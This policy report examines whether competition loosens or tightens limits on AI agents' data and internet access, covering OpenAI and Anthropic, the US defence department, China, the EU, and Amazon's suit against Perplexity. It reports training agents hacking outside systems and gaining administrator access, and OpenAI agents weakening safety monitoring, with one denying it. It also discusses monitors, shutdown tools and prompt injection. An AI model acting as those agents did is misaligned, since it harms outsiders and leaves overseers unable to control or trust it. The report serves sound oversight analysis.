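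Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought stricter isolation would be very burdensome. According to Clubic, he told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, "in Iowa or anywhere else in the world". InfoCom reports that he also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. In September, when people online kept telling him to unplug the models, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer had explained that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

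Adler's objection applies to disconnecting a whole data centre, which OpenAI hasn't done. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, and only the models are confined to the offline web. This makes the limit practical but leaves in place the connections where OpenAI's own agents found weaknesses.

His remark about acting alone bears more directly on competition. Isolation sets a company back less if its rivals slow down at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that summer, without any known agreement, because both had incidents to deal with. It is less clear that either would accept the same setback while the other carried on at full speed.

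The long-term disadvantage of cutting live access depends on how well an offline copy of the web can replace it. If OpenAI is right that frontier training doesn't need the live internet, competition gives it little reason to restore access. But according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI also considers connectivity useful for teaching web skills. Its stated plan to allow broader access later suggests that the offline copy isn't as good.

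### Four explanations for the cuts

Both companies say they cut access for safety reasons. OpenAI said it chose offline training because of the current state of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring and internet security. The companies' decisions support this explanation fairly well. Anthropic first restricted access in cybersecurity tests, where it had found the problem, then in all internal evaluations after it found trouble in ordinary web tasks. OpenAI cut access further after learning in September that its monitoring had been too slow.

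OpenAI's August slowdown had a second cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that hadn't been involved in the July incident. Its framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A commitment written in advance therefore seems to have had some effect, even though the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements in some circumstances.

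What happened in May weakens this explanation. An agent had unauthorised internet access then too, but OpenAI didn't cut access until Hugging Face had exposed an intrusion. OpenAI says the significance of the earlier activity hadn't reached the right people. That may well be true, but it means the company's safety judgement depended partly on an outsider noticing the damage.

Legal and political pressure was growing. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports calls for a federal investigation after the Hugging Face hack, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, mentions efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, and Anthropic briefed officials about its October findings.

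On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed an industry-wide probe that included both companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Anthropic cut live access for all internal evaluations nine days later. The probe is a possible cause, but the date of the official's confirmation is weak evidence of its influence. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, so the companies may have known about the probe long before the public did. The incident itself is also an obvious trigger for OpenAI's first restrictions.

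IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosures about US government websites prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. If so, the directive can't have caused the October cut, because Anthropic announced the cut together with those findings. OpenAI had already resumed training offline by then. Fear of what regulators might do next could have influenced both companies, but no document shows that it did.

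Reputation gives each company a reason to look more careful than the other. On 30 July, Anthropic said its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's and closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic also claimed in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. It now attributed the incidents partly to two alignment problems: Claude's motivated reasoning and its willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

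A desire for good publicity doesn't easily explain the cuts. A company that wanted only that could have announced new safeguards without stopping its training for weeks. Both companies also published details that made them look worse, including OpenAI's missed warnings. But outsiders can't inspect the training environments, so they have to trust the companies' accounts of how strict the new limits are, and the companies had an interest in presenting themselves well.

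**Protecting the research** is the explanation that the press has discussed least. The July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A company that lets this happen could lose its models, its experiments and its confidence in its own test results, even if no outsider complains.

Competition makes that protection more valuable and gives companies a reason to tighten the limit, because an open connection could give away their lead. In July 2025, a year before the incidents, OpenAI was already keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, to stop rivals and foreign states from stealing its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cited the Financial Times. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and it named well-resourced attackers among its reasons for the security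 drive.

The 2025 rule evidently didn't keep OpenAI's agents offline in 2026, so protection against thieves isn't the whole explanation. Most plausibly, both companies were seriously alarmed, and the cuts served both safety and their own interests. Unrestricted agents in training threatened outsiders and the developer, and isolating them didn't take a feature away from any customer. Once an agent is released, safety and self-interest can conflict. The cuts are therefore good evidence that developers will tighten limits at considerable expense, but weak evidence that they will do so when it makes a product less attractive.

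### Other developers, and the way back online

Meta also disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because of an error by an independent testing company, and Engadget includes Google among the companies with reported incidents. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers made comparable cuts. In its report on OpenAI's decision, TechCentral.ie names only Anthropic as an example of another company tightening its security. Some companies may already have kept their training offline without announcing it. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were designed to run without an internet connection well before July.

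It is also unclear whether either company had restored live access by December. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported on 10 November that OpenAI had resumed training with its models disconnected from the internet, and mentioned no change since.

OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it hasn't explained what those would be. Anthropic will restore access only after it establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In a test, its new detection tools blocked all the cases it had already found. That is a sensible minimum, but Anthropic's earlier defences for Claude for Chrome also did well against known attacks and then poorly against the next set.

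Neither company has published a threshold or a date, or named an outside judge. Checking whether a threshold had been met would take a lot of testing, because these failures are rare. Anthropic found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding no failures. The company would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and probably more, since four of the six came from the same scenario.

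OpenAI has made some of the necessary preparations. Its safety cases, the arguments it requires before frontier training can proceed, now cover attacks on the environment by its own agents. Its new Control Room system can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it blocks all requests if the system itself fails. But a faster shutdown helps only if someone, or the automatic monitor, decides to use it, and in September the model ran for hours even though staff had the alert within minutes. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding work, and one of them denied doing so, according to Clubic. OpenAI would have to rule out that kind of interference before it could rely on monitoring in place of isolation.

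### Do the pacing pledges cover access?

In August, leading AI companies signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed the letter, which it describes as a call for greater coordination on pacing. On that description, the letter doesn't oblige anyone to keep an agent offline.

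Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict, and pacing across the industry, which is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. It describes its own restrictions as pacing within a company. For pacing across the industry, it wants governments and companies to coordinate in ways outsiders can verify. Voluntary restrictions may not last, because a company can reverse them at any time, and in February Anthropic had already softened its pledge to pause development.

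The September pledges are more specific but concern who can inspect a developer's work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

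On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because they don't give the evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

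Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. This is closely related to whether OpenAI could safely reconnect its models, but Apollo has no stated power to stop OpenAI from reconnecting them.

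Rivals can't see into each other's training environments, so evaluators could still make a future agreement on access more credible. If evaluators at both companies regularly reported what models could access during training, each company would have less reason to suspect the other of cheating. But the companies would first have to promise a limit, and none of the pledges so far includes one.

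## Does rivalry between states loosen the limits?

Governments buy AI agents, write rules for them and compete with other governments. In 2026 the US defence department ordered its staff to share data more freely because it saw itself as being in a race. China's central authorities kept a popular agent off office computers while Chinese cities paid people to use it. EU governments backed looser data rules for AI, partly to make Europe more competitive. Rivalry was a stated reason for some of this loosening, but rivalry also gives states strong reasons to keep agents isolated.

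### How states differ from companies

A state that falls behind may fear losing a war, whereas a company loses customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". On this view, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse.

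The size of the feared loss matters even if an agent would hardly affect the outcome. In the original two-developer game, a company opened access if its expected loss from accidents was below the 3 it gained in business. Suppose a government values losing a war at minus 1,000 and believes that looser limits would cut its chance of losing by one percentage point. It would then accept an expected loss from accidents of up to 10. The government may also never learn whether its belief was right, because it can't check the forecast if no war happens. Microsoft, by contrast, could see within a year that Bing had barely gained any market share.

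A state can also change the rules it works under. A bank that wants a less restricted agent still has to satisfy its regulator, but a defence department can waive many of its own requirements and write its terms into suppliers' contracts. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that stopping one between sovereign states is harder.

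Secrecy also makes agreements harder to sustain. In the repeated version of the game, a developer keeps its limits if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, because its rival would retaliate against a breach. If the rival needs ten rounds to notice a breach, the chance must be at least about 96%. If the rival never notices, the developer always does better by breaking its limits.

Accidents inside classified networks are also easier to hide. If an agent in one did the kind of damage that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, no outside company would be there to report it.

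Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the US government has allowed exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Their argument doesn't settle whether the two countries' militaries are competing over more ordinary agents. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may also loosen its limits, which could persuade the other side to start racing.

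### The US defence department's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), signed a strategy for making the department an "AI-first" fighting force. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda.

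The Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either risk. He thus told staff to treat moving too slowly as the greater risk, whatever the evidence about a particular system.

The strategy also has specific rules on access to the department's data:

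- Each part of the department must catalogue its data and how to access it, at every level of classification, and hand over its current catalogue within 30 days.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office may order the release of any departmental data to users who have security clearance and a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines".
- Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify this to an under secretary within seven days. The under secretary can resolve the matter or pass it up to the deputy secretary.
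- Intelligence data must get equivalent treatment.

The principle of least privilege requires people who want data to show that they need it, but the third rule shifts much of the burden of justification to people who want to withhold it. Users still need clearance and a valid purpose, and the security guidelines still apply. The rules concern human users, and the strategy doesn't specify what an agent may read on their behalf. But one of its main projects is to develop agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Such agents would presumably need a great deal of this data.

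Wider data sharing might be sensible in a department whose offices guard their files too closely. It also wasn't new, since a May 2021 memorandum had already required catalogues. The strategy's treatment of safeguards is more worrying. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, certification and "authorizations to operate", the security approvals a system needs before anyone can use it. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

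Hegseth also wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. An evaluation that takes two months would have to start before the release, with the developer's help, or finish after soldiers had begun using the model. The magazine Inkstick complains that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology instead of by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though none that would count accidents or leaks.

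Widening access while rushing the checks would erode the limits if staff skipped or waived checks that mattered. It is hard to tell whether they did. The Decoder (2026) reports that the Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, and that the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. But more users doesn't necessarily mean that each agent could read more. A list of the requirements the Barrier Removal Board had waived would be much better evidence.

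The strategy is still the clearest evidence so far that rivalry can motivate looser limits. OpenAI and Meta never said that they widened their agents' access because of each other, but Hegseth named a race as his reason for removing barriers to data. He was also frustrated with slow bureaucracy, and some of the changes might have come without a foreign rival, but the insistence on speed is hard to explain without one. In formal race models, a team with a lead can be more cautious, but Hegseth claimed that the United States was ahead and treated that lead as something to extend.

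### The dispute with Anthropic

The same strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

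Anthropic challenged Hegseth's use of the two laws in court, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought this law required only a reasonable worry that Claude might be unreliable, not a bad motive. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case.

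Anthropic was restricting what the military could use Claude for, and the main disagreement was over those restrictions, not over which files or networks Claude could reach. An agent that isn't allowed to help with mass surveillance can still read the same records for another purpose.

The case mostly concerned Anthropic's access to military systems, which the government feared the company could reach into. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor to models deployed on national security systems. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Such fears give a state a reason to isolate an agent more tightly.

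The dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer that insists on a limit. Dissatisfied private customers can switch to another developer, but Hegseth could also make other contractors stop using Claude in their defence work. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the ruling left contractors to choose between meeting the secretary's demands and risking being labelled a security threat. She argued that Congress wrote the law to address dangers such as foreign sabotage.

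The majority's reasoning might extend to access limits. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges accepted the department's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". A commander could make the same complaint about an agent that stops mid-operation for an approval step that the developer has made impossible to remove. No court has decided such a case.

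The pressure did not make Anthropic give up either restriction, although its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing The Washington Post, reports that in late March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. It is also unclear whether foreign rivalry caused the dispute. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, welcomed the ruling because he didn't want a private company putting its opinions into the chain of command, which a government might object to even if it had no foreign enemies.

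### China and OpenClaw

When OpenClaw became popular in China in early 2026, local governments rushed to support it. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counted six districts that drafted subsidies within a week, beginning with Longgang in Shenzhen on 7 March. They offered free installation, cheap computing power and help for one-person companies. Longgang proposed grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), according to Fortune (2026). The Wuxi Municipal People's Government (2026) advertised up to three years of rent-free office space for one-person companies.

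Some of this support included access to data, such as the government datasets in Changshu's package. Futian, another district of Shenzhen, was already using its own version of OpenClaw for government work, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). When someone applies to change a health permit, the agent downloads and reviews seven types of document, then prepares an opinion for the staff.

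The central authorities were much more cautious. State agencies and the largest banks received notices telling them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some employees couldn't install it even on their own phones if they used the company's network. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that people who had already installed it had to tell their superiors, so that someone could check it and perhaps remove it. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

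The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a list of "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March (Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)). In the Chinese text, the ministry advises companies to run OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, away from important production systems, and to keep full logs (Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*). Programmers should preferably use a virtual machine or sandbox, never grant administrator rights, and require human approval for important operations. A separate warning advises factories against giving the agent system-level permissions in principle, because a wrong command could stop a production line or damage machinery (Huanqiu).

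| Who acted | What they did | Effect on agents' access |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Wuxi and other districts | Proposed subsidies and free installation | More agents in use, with no stated change in permissions |
| Changshu | Offered government datasets | Wider |
| Futian | Gave its own version work on permits and public complaints | Wider, on the government's external network |
| Industry ministry | Advised isolation, minimal permissions and human approval | Narrower, if users comply |
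| Authorities overseeing state bodies and banks | Warned against installing it on office devices | None on those devices, if staff comply |

The two policies are compatible, since a start-up can take Longgang's money and still run its agent in a sandbox. But the subsidies may encourage districts to maximise the number of agents, which gives them little reason to check that each one is properly isolated. Cheng thinks local governments are starting to compete over how many agents are active and how much computing power they use, rather than over companies and jobs, as before. On 22 March a national cybersecurity centre and an industry association issued more guidelines. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet.

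Chinese district governments are competing with each other, and the reports on their subsidies describe local economic aims more than any contest with the United States. The central government, which would be most affected by that contest, did more to restrict OpenClaw than to promote it. China's behaviour is therefore evidence against the idea that national rivalry always loosens limits.

The warnings may also have been partly meant to restrict foreign technology. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* points out that the agent's original developer is Austrian. But the ministry's stated concerns, such as malicious add-ons and stolen passwords, would apply to software from anywhere. Futian's agent fits both explanations, security and foreign origin, because it ran under the government's existing cloud security and a Chinese company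 had adapted it.

### The EU's proposals on data

In Europe, the competition is mainly economic. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal followed two reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the proposal's aims as cutting red tape and improving competitiveness.

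One of the changes concerns the use of personal data in AI. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known. Another, "legitimate interest", requires the company to show that it has a definite and lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The proposed Article 88 bis would state that companies may rely on this ground when they develop or operate an AI system. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI developers often already rely on it for training, though lawyers dispute whether they may.

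Critics disagree about how much this would change. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues that AI companies would automatically have an overriding interest and wouldn't need anyone's consent, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) argues more narrowly that lawmakers would keep the three-part test but settle in advance part of what a company now has to prove in each case. The second reading seems closer to the wording, although companies would certainly cite the new article whenever someone challenged them.

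Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, also objects to favouring one technology. He complains that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal "if done with an AI agent" (Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*). The governments' text refers to people's right to object and companies' duty to take protective measures, but critics reply that both already apply.

Critics of the competitiveness argument say most European companies lack the data and money to compete with American ones, so the benefits could go abroad. American and Chinese companies operating in Europe could also use the new article, so it would improve European companies' relative position only if the current rules hold them back more than their rivals. That may be true, because small companies are less able to afford lawyers, but large companies have far more data to use once the law allows it.

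None of this was law by December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the groups in Parliament still far apart. The Council had also wavered over the AI clause, which its presidency moved into the explanatory preamble in May and a new presidency moved back in September. The desire to compete hasn't overridden every objection.

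Most of the debate is about training data, not the data an agent can read in use. Training a model on old social media posts doesn't give an agent access to anyone's mailbox. But because Article 88 bis also covers operating an AI system, it could affect agents directly. If a user connects her inbox, she can give permission for her own data but not for that of the people who wrote to her. The company needs a legal ground for processing their messages, and the new article would probably make one easier to claim. The same could apply to an app like Muse that builds pages about a user's relatives and friends.

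Even then, the article would loosen only the legal limits. The user would still have to connect the account, and her employer or mail provider could still refuse.

### Why rivalry also keeps agents isolated

A rival makes speed more valuable to a state, but it also makes leaks more harmful. Suppose faster agents are worth 3 units to a defence ministry and carry a 1% chance of leaking its war plans. If no enemy would use the plans, a leak might do 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 1, so the ministry should accept the risk. With an enemy, speed might be worth 6 units, but a leak might do 1,000 units of harm, an expected loss of 10, so the ministry should keep the agents away from the plans.

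States can avoid some of this conflict by bringing the agent to the data. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put commercial models such as Grok on the US department's classified and unclassified networks. Since a classified network is separate from the public internet, an agent there can read more secrets without gaining an easy way to send them out. A government can therefore widen access inside the network and keep the outer boundary as strict as before. The January strategy strongly promotes data sharing among people with clearance, but it contains no instruction to connect classified systems to the open web.

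The boundary doesn't remove every risk. Intelligence files contain a lot of text that adversaries wrote, such as intercepted emails, so a prompt injection could reach an agent that has never been online. An attacker couldn't easily use it to steal anything, but it might distort an analysis that officers rely on.

Internal divisions limit this kind of damage. If an agent can read only one office's files, an attacker who hijacks it can affect only that office's work. Rules that make it harder to refuse a data request weaken those divisions, and testing is the obvious way to find out whether an agent can be trusted without them. Hegseth told his department to speed up both the data sharing and the testing. If something goes wrong on a classified network as a result, outsiders are unlikely to learn about it.

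## When does competition close data to AI agents?

Even if a user connects all her accounts and turns off every approval requirement, her agent can't get data from a shop or mail provider that blocks it. Some companies that hold data also compete with the companies that make agents, so they have a reason to refuse access. In those cases competition tightens the limits on agents, though this doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

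### Why a shop might refuse a sale

A shop gains a sale when an agent buys from it. But the agent ignores advertisements, and its user may get used to asking the agent first, which would let the agent's developer steer the next purchase to another shop. Other companies sell the data itself. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to AI companies, and a program that copies the posts for free undercuts the price.

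Competition tends to close data to AI agents when a shop competes with an agent's developer, and to open it when shops compete with each other. Suppose a shop earns $3 from each purchase, plus $1 from advertising if the customer browses the site herself. If the shop admits agents, it earns $3 from each agent's user. If it blocks them, it earns $4 from each user who visits the site herself and nothing from those who go elsewhere. Blocking is therefore more profitable only if more than 75% of those users visit the site themselves. A dominant shop can afford to block agents, but a small one would lose too many customers.

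If the shop also expects to lose an amount s to fraud and complaints each time an agent shops for someone, it earns 3 − s per user by admitting agents. If k is 90%, it earns 3.6 by blocking them, so it blocks even when s is zero. A shop without advertising would earn only 2.7 by blocking, so it would block only if s were above 0.3. A block by a company that sells a lot of advertising is therefore weak evidence that agents are dangerous.

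### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

The most important test so far is Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent to Perplexity, in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. The letter says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

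In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in customers' accounts, identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Its objections concern both security and commerce. Kaba cited reports that prompt injections could make Comet steal data, and complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. He also complained that Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents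 to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Perplexity called Amazon's stated reasons a pretext. It told the court that Amazon was really worried about agents that can't see its advertising and won't buy extra products, according to Courthouse News. It also accused Amazon of trying to eliminate a competitor to its own agent tools. Outside court, Perplexity argued that people have a right to an assistant that acts on their behalf, Customer Experience Dive reported.

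### Who "accesses" a website when an agent shops?

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she extended a principle from an older case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have agreed to it.

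The digital-rights group EFF objected that this would undermine competition and let a company make unwelcome research a crime just by sending the researcher a letter. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start.

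On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning, which depends on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or company. They considered the agent a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

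The Ninth Circuit judges kept their ruling narrow. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now have claims against them. He saw no easy answer, because people risk liability for ordinary browsing if every site can set legally binding barriers, but Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly.

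If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling, developers will have a legal reason to prefer an agent design that is harder to contain. Ropes & Gray advise developers that agents working through the user's own device are less likely to raise problems under the CFAA than agents that contact a website from the developer's servers. Muse, dots and Claude Duet all run on cloud computers, so they may have less legal protection than Comet. But an agent in the user's own browser can share all her logins, and at that point, as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* puts it, "it's basically the user". An agent on a separate cloud computer, with only the accounts she has chosen, is usually easier to isolate.

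### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* quotes the August opinion, in which the court said a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

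Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation could matter a lot, because the August ruling depended on the servers' behavior. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

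On 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but let the claims about Perplexity's agent on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling means only that those claims could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges. Thirteen months after Amazon sued, the courts still hadn't decided whether it can keep out an agent sent by its own customer.

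On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that such details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

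### Slack and WhatsApp

Other owners have changed the terms of the interfaces that outside software uses to connect. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, banned outside apps from copying its customers' messages in bulk or training language models on them. It also limited commercial apps that it hadn't approved for its marketplace to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need about 46 days to copy a million messages.

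The change hurt companies such as Glean, whose product builds a searchable index of everything a customer's staff have written. Glean's customers owned the messages and wanted Glean to have them. Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data, but it also sells AI agents and search tools that work inside Slack. It let approved apps search messages live without keeping copies. This improves security, since a thief who breaks into the app finds no archive there, but it also prevents Salesforce's rivals from building a better index than Salesforce's.

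Meta's restriction on WhatsApp is harder to justify on security grounds. In October 2025, Meta announced that general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, would have to leave WhatsApp's interface for businesses by 15 January 2026. Businesses could still use AI to answer their customers, and Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots were straining a system it had built for customer service. The chatbots could read only the messages users chose to send them, not users' other conversations, so the ban protected very little private data.

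Competition authorities responded quickly. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a similar order. Meta then offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee. The fee fits Meta's explanation and the commercial one equally well, because it would both pay for the extra load and make competing with Meta's assistant more expensive.

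### Websites that turn crawlers away

Many websites have tried to keep out crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. They mostly use robots.txt, a file where a site lists the programs it doesn't want. The best baseline is a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used archived robots.txt files and terms of service to trace how the rules had changed on about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three large collections of AI training data.

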